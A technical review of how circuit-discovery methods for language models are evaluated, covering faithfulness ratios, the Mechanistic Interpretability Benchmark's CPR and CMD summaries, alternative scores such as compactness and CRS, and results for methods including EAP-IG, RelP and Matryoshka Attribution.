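The ratio of averages is 9.1 / 10.1, or 0.90. The average of ratios is 4.19, almost entirely because of the third prompt, where changing the name barely affects the full model's output.

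Wang and colleagues got their 87% by dividing one average by another. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to compute a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, which gave a substantially higher figure for the same circuit. They also found that few individual prompts scored near 100%, and some scored above 10,000%, even though the average looked reasonable. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that researchers should report the worst cases too.

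Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of this variation harmless. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no circuit had to fit several prompts, and the extreme scores remained. On one subject-verb agreement prompt, GPT-2 small's circuit was off by about 20, where 0 would be a perfect match. The extreme scores occurred mainly on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing by that effect, the gap tended to be smaller on those prompts.

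Division by a small number explains only part of this, because the ratio would stay the same if the circuit's error shrank in proportion to the model's effect. Wu and colleagues found that the error shrinks more slowly, and they attribute this to how individual edges respond. The most important edges contribute much more on prompts with a strong effect than on prompts with a weak one, while the contributions of the many minor edges hardly change. A circuit keeps the important edges and drops the minor ones, so on a weak prompt the dropped contributions are large relative to the total, which makes the ratio worse. The correlations held for three tasks on both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

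They favour the ratio of averages because it gives little weight to prompts on which the model does little. It also matches how most methods search, since they add up each edge's scores over all prompts before choosing a circuit. Mueller and colleagues' formula is a ratio of averages, because each m in it is an average over prompts.

The ratio of averages also has weaknesses. Overshoots on some prompts can cancel shortfalls on others, as with any averaged logit difference. Miller and colleagues note that the ratio can also become extremely large if the model's effects have opposite signs on different prompts and nearly cancel. This is unlikely on the standard tasks, where Wu and colleagues rarely saw a negative effect. Their explanation accounts for the extreme scores better than for the ordinary spread. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the indirect object circuit, scores for the middle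 half of the prompts alone spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a benchmark that reports only the ratio of averages doesn't show this spread.

Even on a single prompt, the error can rise as the circuit grows. On the prompt mentioned above, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of only 0.27, but adding more edges raised the error to about 80 before it fell again. To remove low errors that occur by chance, Wu and colleagues assign each circuit size the worst error found at that size or any larger one.

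### The same task in different words

A score also depends on which prompts the researcher counts as examples of the task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in many sentence patterns and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they tested the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". On that second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a lead of 0.07. The first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form a lead of 0.22.

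Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B carry over from one version of a task to another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty (three people instead of two, for example) or the subject matter (single letters instead of names). For each version, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges and scored it on other versions with the same faithfulness ratio that Mueller and colleagues use. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on a new version than the circuit found on that version, by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

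Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Only 3 of the 21 pairs for the indirect object task transferred both ways, compared with all 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence. The largest drop they describe was in a task where the model is given a list of objects in boxes and outputs what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the model's effect were equally strong on both, the circuit would score about 0.60 on a test set with half of each. Changing only the mix of questions could therefore move the score anywhere between 0.27 and 0.93.

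The counts probably overstate how often the model uses a different mechanism. Even a small shortfall can count as a failure if it is detectable, and the allowance for chance covers the test prompts but not the prompts used in the search. EAP-IG can return noticeably different circuits for two samples of prompts with the same wording, though a modified method from Wu and colleagues reduces this problem. But the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is too large to explain this way, and the scores fell steadily as the two objects' positions moved further apart.

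A circuit found on a mix of prompts can score well even if it combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about boxes. They also searched for a separate circuit for each task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks rely on different parts of the model. The mixed circuit still scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit. Nearly all of its edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits.

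Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by their edge scores before the search and then finding one circuit per group. The grouping largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, it often did no better than a random split. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task as humans define it, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

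### Fixing the protocol

Because these choices change the score, benchmark designers fix them for every method. Mueller and colleagues supply the prompts and their counterfactual partners, and apply the same ablation and ratio to every method's circuits. If one method scores 0.7 and another 0.8 on the same task and model at the same circuit size, the difference comes from the circuits. Wang and colleagues' 87% can't be compared in this way with the 0.6 at which Hanna and colleagues' EAP circuits levelled off, because the two tests used different replacement values, baselines and component types.

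A shared protocol makes scores comparable even if its choices are poor, and those choices can change which of two circuits ranks higher. For example, a circuit without the head that detects a repeated name could score well with the swapped-names counterfactual and badly with the Sally prompt. A benchmark with only one of these counterfactuals would rank that circuit consistently, but its results would not show that the other counterfactual reverses the ranking.

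A benchmark that scores with counterfactual activations may also favour methods that search with them over methods that use averages, learned constants or no ablation at all. In the Tracr experiment, methods that searched with one kind of ablation did poorly against a standard based on another, but perfectly once the two matched. Mueller and colleagues' baselines include EAP with more than one replacement value, which gives some idea of how much matching the benchmark's ablation helps. No such comparison is possible for information flow routes, which are found without ablation, and a low score could mean either that the routes are wrong or that they describe something other than what the benchmark measures.

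## Turning many faithfulness scores into one number per method

Most localization methods rank edges and let the researcher decide how many to keep. A single faithfulness score therefore tests a ranking at only one cut-off. Mueller and colleagues instead score each method's circuits at ten sizes and combine the scores into one number in two ways, called CPR and CMD. Both give most of the weight to circuits far larger than anyone could study by hand.

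### Why one size is not enough

Suppose method A's circuit scores 0.6 with 1% of the edges and 0.8 with 10%, while method B's scores 0.3 and 1.0 at those sizes. A researcher who reports only one size can make either method look better, by choosing 1% for A or 10% for B. Comparing circuits of different sizes is no easier, because we have no rule for deciding whether 0.9 with 5% of the edges is better than 0.8 with 1%.

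Real curves cross in this way. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on fifteen combinations of model and task. A learned-mask method introduced in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) had lower average faithfulness than the other methods at small circuit sizes and higher average faithfulness at large ones.

Mueller and colleagues fix a set of circuit sizes and require every method to supply a circuit of each size. A shared score threshold would give circuits of different sizes for different methods, because each method's scores have their own scale.

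### Measuring the size of a circuit

Some methods select edges, others select whole nodes, and a few select individual neurons, by which Mueller and colleagues mean single dimensions of a node's output vector. To put all of these on one scale, they count a node as all of its outgoing edges and a neuron as a fraction of them:

|C| = Σ ( |N(u) ∩ N(C)| / |N(u)| )

The sum runs over the edges (u,v) in the circuit, where N(u) is the set of neurons in node u and N(C) is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit includes all of u's neurons and as one half if it includes half of them. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a proportion.

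A single node can use up many of the edges a circuit is allowed, especially if the node is in an early layer. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head is counted as having three separate inputs, as Hanna and colleagues do. An attention head in the first layer then has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, because it feeds every later head and MLP block as well as the output. A head in the last layer has only two. The smallest circuit in the benchmark can contain at most 0.1% of the edges, or 32, so a single first-layer head would exceed this limit and the next three.

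A node-level method would therefore often return an empty circuit at the smallest sizes. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by running their node-level methods on neurons. Each node in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so one neuron of a first-layer head counts as 409/768 of an edge, or about half. These methods still score poorly, and they suggest the reason is that each node counts as many edges. Counting nodes this way is reasonable, since keeping a node keeps all its connections, but it means that a low score doesn't show that a node-level method chose the wrong nodes.

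### From ten scores to an area

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the value 1:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here k is the proportion of edges in the circuit C_k, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Computing either exactly would require a circuit of every size, so the benchmark uses ten sizes and joins the scores with straight lines. This is the trapezoidal rule:

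CPR ≈ Σ ½ · (k_{i+1} − k_i) · ( f(C_{k_i}) + f(C_{k_{i+1}}) )

For CMD, |1 − f| takes the place of f. Collecting the terms for each size shows how much each of the ten scores contributes:

| Proportion of edges | Most edges allowed in GPT-2 small | Weight of the score in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.0005 |
| 0.002 | 64 | 0.002 |
| 0.005 | 162 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 324 | 0.0075 |
| 0.02 | 649 | 0.02 |
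| 0.05 | 1,624 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 3,249 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 6,498 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 16,245 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 32,491 | 0.25 |

The weights add up to 0.999 because the curve starts at 0.001. The sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is measured on a linear one, so the part of the curve above 10% of the edges makes up 90% of the width. The score at 50% counts for more than twice as much as the scores at the seven smallest sizes combined. At 1% of the edges, replacing a useless circuit with a perfect one raises CPR by only 0.0075.

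At full size every circuit is the whole model and scores 1, which gives every method 0.25 of CPR for nothing. Consider a random ordering that recovers nothing until half the edges are in and reaches 1 when all of them are. The only area under its curve is a triangle of width 0.5 and height 1:

CPR = ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

CMD = 0.999 − 0.25 ≈ 0.75

Results on real models are close to this. Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random score and averaged the results of three such rankings. Depending on the model and task, CPR was between 0.25 and 0.32, and CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. A method can do worse than random scores if its circuits push the model towards the wrong answer. Information flow routes had a CPR of 0.09 for Llama-3.1 8B on the indirect object task, which is possible only if faithfulness was negative at some sizes.

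Now consider a method that recovers nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% onwards:

CMD = (0.05 − 0.001) × 1 + ½ × (0.1 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.049 + 0.025 = 0.074

Its CPR is 0.925. Both numbers are far better than the random baseline's, yet in GPT-2 small the method would have failed completely with 1,624 edges. If it recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5%, its CMD would fall to 0.034. Several of the benchmark's baselines score 0.02 or 0.03 for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Such scores leave little room for errors at large sizes, but they show almost nothing about circuits with a few hundred edges. Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, and the part of the curve up to 2% makes up less than 2% of the total width.

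CMD still separates methods well when their curves stay low beyond 10%. A score of 0.4, for instance, can't come from failure at small sizes alone. Mueller and colleagues say their way of combining faithfulness and size is useful mainly for comparing methods, not as an absolute measure. They also note that nobody can work out in advance the best and worst possible scores for a realistic model.

### Overshoot

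Overshoot, or faithfulness above 1, raises CPR and can offset failures elsewhere on the curve. For example, if the method that recovers nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% instead scored 1.5 at 20% and 50% of the edges, its CPR would rise from 0.925 to 1.225, while its CMD would worsen from 0.074 to 0.374. If it scored 0.5 at those two sizes, CPR would fall to 0.625, but CMD would still be 0.374 because it measures the size of an error regardless of direction.

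High CPR scores in the benchmark involve a lot of overshoot. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 for their method on the benchmark's private test data, the highest on its leaderboard in September 2026. Since the full-size circuit always scores 1, the other nine scores must have a weighted average of about 7. On average, then, these smaller circuits move the logit difference about seven times as far from the fully ablated value as the whole model does. They contain parts that strongly promote the correct answer, but their output is very different from the model's.

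CPR also varies widely between tasks. One version of EAP-IG scored 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B on the indirect object task and 0.99 for Llama-3.1 8B on arithmetic, so a plain average over tasks depends heavily on the tasks with the most overshoot. The leaderboard of Mueller and colleagues therefore also shows a second average, taken after a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), maps each score to between 0 and 1. This turns 3.20 into 0.96, 0.99 into 0.73 and the random baseline's 0.25 into 0.56. The sigmoid reduces the influence of large scores, but overshoot still raises a method's average.

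For any single set of circuits, CPR and CMD together show how much of the error is overshoot. Let S be the area where the curve falls short of 1 and O the area where it exceeds 1. Ignoring the missing 0.001, CPR = 1 − S + O and CMD = S + O, so

S = (1 − CPR + CMD) / 2

O = (CPR − 1 + CMD) / 2

A CPR of 2.3 would therefore require a CMD of at least 1.3 if both were measured on the same circuits. The benchmark measures them on different circuits, so it can correctly report a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 for exact edge patching on GPT-2 small's indirect object task. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, which are the most helpful ones. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so strongly harmful edges also enter the circuit early. This is why the same edge scores can do well on both metrics, and why S and O can't be calculated from the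 published pairs.

### Does CMD punish correct answers?

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that this use of absolute values makes CMD penalize methods for correctly identifying harmful components. Such a component enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness, which worsens the method's CMD score.

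An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's behaviour is the sum of one large helpful part (+0.6), one harmful part (−0.2) and twelve small helpful parts (+0.05 each), which add up to 1. A method that ranks all of them correctly by absolute value adds the large part first and the harmful one second, so faithfulness falls from 0.6 to 0.4 before the small parts raise it to 1. Its average distance from 1 over the fourteen steps is 0.31. A method that wrongly ranks the harmful part last reaches 1 after nine steps, rises to 1.2, and returns to 1 when it adds the harmful part. Its average distance is only 0.16, even though its ranking is worse.

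The result reverses if only a few parts help. For example, a model might have three helpful parts of +0.4, one harmful part of −0.2 and 96 parts that do nothing. The correct ranking reaches 1 after four steps and stays there, for an average distance of 0.01. The method that puts the harmful part last stays at 1.2 for nearly the whole curve, for an average distance of 0.20. The objection therefore applies to behaviours that depend on many weak contributions, and CMD works as intended when a few strong parts produce most of the behaviour. Contributions in real models may not add up as neatly as in either example, but the direction of the bias clearly depends on the behaviour.

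In both cases, the ranking for CMD also discards the sign, so distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones doesn't improve a method's score. Edin and colleagues suggest this may be why their gradient method beats EAP-IG on CPR but only matches it on CMD. They have a stake in CPR because their method does better on it, but the point about signs follows from the definition of CMD.

### Compactness

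Arora and colleagues also have a method that does very well on CPR, but they criticize the metric because faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes can hide poor results at others, and because the linear size scale lets large circuits dominate. Their alternative, *compactness*, avoids both problems by replacing faithfulness with an accuracy, which can't exceed 1, and measuring circuit size on a logarithmic scale.

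The accuracy at size k is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual prompt's answer:

IIA(k) = share of prompts with logit(y) > logit(y′)

IIA stands for interchange intervention accuracy, y is the right answer to the original prompt and y′ is the right answer to the counterfactual one. Compactness is the area under this curve on the logarithmic scale, divided by the width of the scale:

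compactness = [ Σ (log k_{i+1} − log k_i) · ½ · ( IIA(k_i) + IIA(k_{i+1}) ) ] / (log k_n − log k_1)

With sizes from 0.001 to 1, each tenfold increase in size gets a third of the weight. This includes the part of the curve from 0.1% to 1% of the components, which gets less than 1% of the weight in CPR.

The choice of scale matters because a method can be tuned to it. Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by drawing a random circuit size at each training step and adjusting the scores so that a circuit of that size keeps the right answer. Arora and colleagues got higher CPR when they drew sizes evenly from the whole range, and higher compactness when they drew small sizes more often. They also trained two older kinds of learned mask at a fixed size, and these had high CPR but lower compactness than a simple gradient method.

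Replacing faithfulness with accuracy hides some partial effects. A component that moves the logits halfway towards the right answer does not change accuracy if the wrong answer stays ahead. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference registers such effects better. As with any measure of accuracy, a circuit scores higher on compactness if it corrects the model's mistakes. Compactness also subtracts no baseline, so with the Sally prompt as the counterfactual, an empty circuit that leans slightly towards "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the rest would have an accuracy of 0.5.

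### The circuit recognition score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues keep faithfulness but cap it at 1. Their *circuit recognition score* (CRS) is a weighted average over the sizes tested:

CRS = Σ w_j · min(1, f(ℓ_j)) / Σ w_j

Here ℓ_j is the jth circuit size, and the weight w_j is the spacing of the sizes around it on a logarithmic scale. For most sizes, this is half the difference between the logarithms of the two neighbouring sizes. The idea comes from search engines and drug screening, where a good ranking puts the useful items near the top. For the benchmark's ten proportions, the weights are nearly equal (9% to 11% each), so CRS is close to a plain average of the ten capped scores.

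The random ordering described earlier has a CRS of 0.09. The method that recovers nothing at sizes up to 5% and everything from 10% has a CRS of 0.39, and one that recovers nothing below 1% and everything from 1% has a CRS of 0.70. The CMD scores of the last two methods, 0.074 and 0.007, both look close to perfect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the choice of summary can reverse a comparison. They plot two faithfulness curves for Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement, using circuits made of attention heads. One curve rises from the smallest circuits on. The other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, and later overshoots. The last two columns apply the formulas for S and O, which works here because both metrics describe the same curve.

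| Curve | CPR | CMD | CRS | Shortfall S | Overshoot O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Late | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The late curve is better on CPR and slightly better on CMD, while the early curve is clearly better on CRS. Overshoot explains only part of the late curve's lead on CPR. The late curve also has less total shortfall, so it must be closer to full recovery at the larger sizes, which make up most of the area. The early curve is better for very small circuits, such as those with 1% of the model's 448 heads, which is four or five heads. Whether that matters more than better recovery with dozens of heads depends on what the researcher wants to do with the circuit.

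Overshoot has a larger effect in the comparison with Matryoshka Attribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, and found that most of the circuits' lead on CPR came from overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve was 1.0 for those circuits and 9.1 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, or average CMDs of 0.92 and 0.24. By this measure, the released circuits are further from the model than random rankings of edges usually are. However, Arora and colleagues had trained their method to maximize the logit difference, and overshoot is consistent with that goal. Their method also had the higher CRS for faithfulness, because its curve rose earlier.

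### Matching the summary to the purpose

CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that promote an answer, for example to strengthen or weaken them, and doesn't mind if the circuit behaves differently from the model. CMD is better for explaining how the model arrives at its output, including the parts that suppress it, as long as circuits with a tenth of the edges or more are still useful. Compactness measures how early a ranking gets the answer right. CRS measures how early it recovers the strength of the model's preference, and gives partial credit for partial recovery.

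Neither of the newer scores counts any excess, so a circuit that overshoots the model sevenfold scores the same as one that matches it. A researcher looking for a small circuit that also replicates the model needs CMD's distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale, or the ten faithfulness scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting several summaries of each curve. If the ten scores were published, readers could calculate all of these summaries except compactness, which also requires the circuit's accuracy at each size.

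## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's circuit track and its results

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 with two tracks. One tests methods for finding a specific concept inside a model's activations. The circuit track tests localization methods and uses the same prompts, ablation and circuit sizes for every method, so that only the circuits differ. The best average CPR on this track rose from about 1.6 among the original baselines to 5.6 in September 2026. Most of the rise came from one method that learns its ranking by training on nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better circuits.

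### Tasks and models

The track has four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose indirect object identification and arithmetic because other researchers had studied them at length. They also chose two multiple-choice tasks that few researchers had studied, since methods may improve only on the same few tasks if everyone tests on those.

In the arithmetic task, the model must add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits, and the prompts use six different phrasings. The first multiple-choice task uses synthetic prompts that contain the answer. For example, a prompt might include the statement that a box is brown, a question about the box's colour and four lettered options, so the model only has to match the colour to its letter. The other multiple-choice questions are grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a common test of language models. ARC's easy and challenge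 sets are separate tasks in the benchmark because accuracy on them differs so much.

The table shows how often each of the four pretrained models generates the right answer. The benchmark includes only the combinations in bold.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | **92%** | **99%** | **83%** | **71%** |
| Synthetic multiple choice | 6% | **100%** | **100%** | **92%** |
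| Addition | 0% | 37% | 65% | **96%** |
| Subtraction | 10% | 29% | 43% | **88%** |
| ARC easy | 3% | 73% | **79%** | **93%** |
| ARC challenge | 3% | 58% | 59% | **79%** |

A circuit for a task that the model can't do would explain very little, so the track includes only tasks on which the model reaches at least 75% accuracy, according to Arad and colleagues. Gemma and Qwen fall below that threshold on arithmetic. They also split numbers into single digits, so a two-digit answer has no single logit to measure.

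Llama's 71% on the indirect object task is also below the cutoff, but the benchmark keeps this pair. Generating the answer is a strict test, because the model fails if it continues with "the" or "his" instead of a name. GPT-2 small gets 92% on this test, although Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of their prompts. Llama probably also gives the right name the higher probability on more than 71% of prompts.

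If addition and subtraction count separately, this leaves twelve model-task pairs. Llama accounts for six of them and GPT-2 small for one, so an average over the benchmark mostly reflects results on the larger models. Methods that need too much compute to run on Llama or Gemma have scores on only three pairs. The track also includes a fifth model, specially trained to contain a known circuit that methods can be checked against.

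### Counterfactuals, data splits and entries

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner. In both multiple-choice tasks, the partner has different answer letters or a different order of options, which changes the right answer. If an ARC prompt's partner keeps the same science question and only reorders the options, the model's computations on the question itself are the same in both runs. The circuit can then leave out components that recall the relevant fact while the model processes the question, without becoming less faithful. A faithful ARC circuit may therefore mostly show how the model turns an answer into a letter.

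Entrants search for circuits on training prompts, tune their methods on validation prompts and can check their progress on a public test set. The leaderboard uses a private test set that entrants never see. For the indirect object task, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names would do badly on them.

The indirect object task has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 in each test set, while the synthetic multiple-choice task has 110 training prompts and 50 in each test set. Small differences between methods on the multiple-choice task could easily be due to chance.

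Entrants upload either a score for every component or nine ready-made circuits, one for each size from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. The tenth size is the full model. If an entrant uploads scores, the benchmark builds the circuits by keeping the highest-scoring components. The option to upload ready-made circuits allows methods that choose a separate set of edges for each size to take part too.

### The 2025 baselines

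Mueller and colleagues ran the common methods. The table shows their CMD scores (0 is best) on five of the pairs. The last column averages over all the pairs, with addition and subtraction merged into one.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Synthetic choice, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
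| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
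| Node patching with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average for both CMD and CPR. Its lead over plain EAP on CMD is tiny (0.068 against 0.075), and plain EAP would be slightly ahead if the indirect object task on Qwen were excluded. The case for EAP-IG is much stronger on CPR, where it averages 1.56 and plain EAP averages 0.93.

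Searching with counterfactual activations worked better than searching with averages or learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also scores circuits with counterfactual activations. They add that the counterfactual pairs isolate the distinction each task is about. Both reasons apply, and the scores don't separate their effects. The comparison is also a weak test of Li and Janson's learned constants. They preferred to learn the constants together with the mask, but Mueller and colleagues didn't have the resources to do that, so they learned the constants first and then used them in EAP.

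Node-level methods did badly on CMD, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the number of edges each node uses up. The pattern is less clear on CPR. On synthetic multiple choice, node patching with integrated gradients scored 1.87 for Llama and 1.71 for Gemma, compared with 1.05 and 1.64 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Information flow routes did better than random scores on eight of the eleven columns, mostly by small margins.

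UGS came close to EAP-IG on CMD but was less competitive on CPR. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues partly attributed this to UGS's training objective, which is to preserve the model's output rather than to find only the parts that help.

The most surprising result is that EAP, which approximates exact edge patching with less compute, scored far better than exact patching on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures each edge alone, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. They note that the second explanation can't fully explain the result, because UGS considers many edges together and wasn't the best method either.

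Later comparisons of exact patching with gradient approximations had mixed results. Arora and colleagues ran exact patching on whole nodes, which takes much less compute than patching edges, and its CPR was on average 0.16 lower than that of a gradient approximation. On the indirect object task with Llama, exact patching scored 0.42 on the validation data and the approximation scored 1.80. Exact patching did better when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked only attention heads. With heads ranked by signed effect, it averaged 0.59 on their circuit recognition score for faithfulness, compared with 0.53 for EAP and 0.48 for EAP-IG. A closer approximation to single-edge effects therefore doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

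### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The benchmark's first organized competition was a shared task at BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on analysing language models. Three teams submitted eight methods, and Arad and colleagues reported the results on the private test set.

Mondorf's team combined existing methods. One version averaged the edge scores from EAP and both kinds of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method of Bhaskar and colleagues, so that training began from a reasonable circuit. A hybrid averaged the scores from all four methods and had the highest CPR of the three versions, or tied for it, on each pair the team entered:

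| Pair | EAP-IG, blending inputs | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 2.43 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Synthetic choice, Qwen | 1.16 | 1.19 |

The first two gains are large. The third is small for a test set of 50 questions. The team had no results for Gemma or Llama.

Nikankin's team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to choose edges from them. The same edge could get a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data (bootstrapping) and discarded edges whose sign wasn't consistent. Then they reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the remaining edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. Finally, they replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming,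 which searches for the best set of edges as a whole.

Arad and colleagues call this entry's CMD scores especially strong. They suggest that removing inconsistent edges acts as regularization, which makes the circuit behave more like the full model. But the entry scored 0.45 on synthetic multiple choice with Llama, much worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. On the other eight columns it entered, the two averages are practically equal, at 0.034 and 0.035. Its average CPR was slightly higher than EAP-IG's, 1.74 against 1.68. Choosing edges more carefully seems to have helped a little in most cases, but it made one result much worse.

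Brunello's team scored complete paths from the input to the output. Ablating an edge affects every path that runs through it, while their method removes the effect of only one path by changing the messages along it. The method did very well on the indirect object task in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. On the same task in Qwen, its CMD was 0.57 and its CPR 0.35, which is barely better than random. The CMD of exact edge patching worsens similarly between the two models. This suggests that results on GPT-2 small alone are a poor basis for choosing a method.

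### RelP: changing the gradient

EAP-IG improves on EAP by computing gradients at several points. Relevance patching (RelP) computes them only once but changes the rules for computing them. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested RelP on Llama in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They had developed the method at the same time as another group and used that group's name for it.

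RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as linear while calculating the gradient. It fixes the attention patterns, the factors that rescale activations between layers, and the gates inside the MLP blocks at their values for the current prompt. This doesn't change how the model runs or how the finished circuit is tested.

One correction is necessary for MLP blocks that multiply two quantities computed from the same input. With the gate fixed, such a block has the form

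h(x) = s · (Ax) · (Bx)

where x is the input, s is the fixed gate value, and A and B are learned weights. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2h(x), since each of the two factors contributes the whole product once. Credit would therefore double every time it passed through such a block. RelP halves the gradient there, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

On the benchmark's Llama tasks, RelP had an average CMD of 0.08, the same as plain EAP and slightly better than the 0.10 of EAP-IG with blended inputs. The paper overstates this result by calling RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark, since RelP had a clear lead only on the ARC challenge set, with 0.15 against 0.18 for EAP. It was level with the best methods on the indirect object task and arithmetic, and behind on the other two tasks. RelP's scores are also for whichever version of it worked best.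 Its practical advantage is that it matched EAP-IG with less computation.

RelP did worse in the node-level comparison that accompanied Matryoshka Attribution. Its average CPR on the validation data was 0.72, while integrated gradients with ten blends averaged 1.30. On GPT-2's indirect object task it scored 0.25, no better than a random ordering, probably partly because it holds attention patterns fixed. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, some heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and RelP can't credit them for this. A version that let credit flow through the attention patterns scored 1.41 on the same task, but the same change lowered the score on Llama from 1.11 to 0.41.

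### Matryoshka Attribution: training on retained behaviour

Matryoshka Attribution is the learned-mask method behind the jump to 5.6. Older learned masks train for one circuit size at a time, with a penalty that pushes the mask towards that size. Matryoshka Attribution learns one ranking for all sizes. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a circuit size k at random and take one prompt with its counterfactual partner.
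2. Turn the current scores into mask values that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation blended with its counterfactual value according to the mask.
4. Measure the logit difference, and adjust the scores to increase it.

The mask value of a component h is

mask(h) = σ( s(h) + c )

where s(h) is its learned score, σ is the sigmoid function and c is a constant shared by all components. The method chooses c so that the mask values sum to k. A larger k raises c and therefore every mask value, so the order of the components never changes. Smaller circuits always fit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name.

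The method is related to EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues prove that its first training step, averaged over the random sizes, gives approximately the same ranking as a weighted form of integrated gradients. On the validation data, the node-level circuits had an average CPR of 1.33 after that step, 2.06 after 500 steps, and 2.30 after 5,000. Most of the advantage over gradient methods therefore comes from continuing to train with other components already ablated, which lets the scores reflect how components work together.

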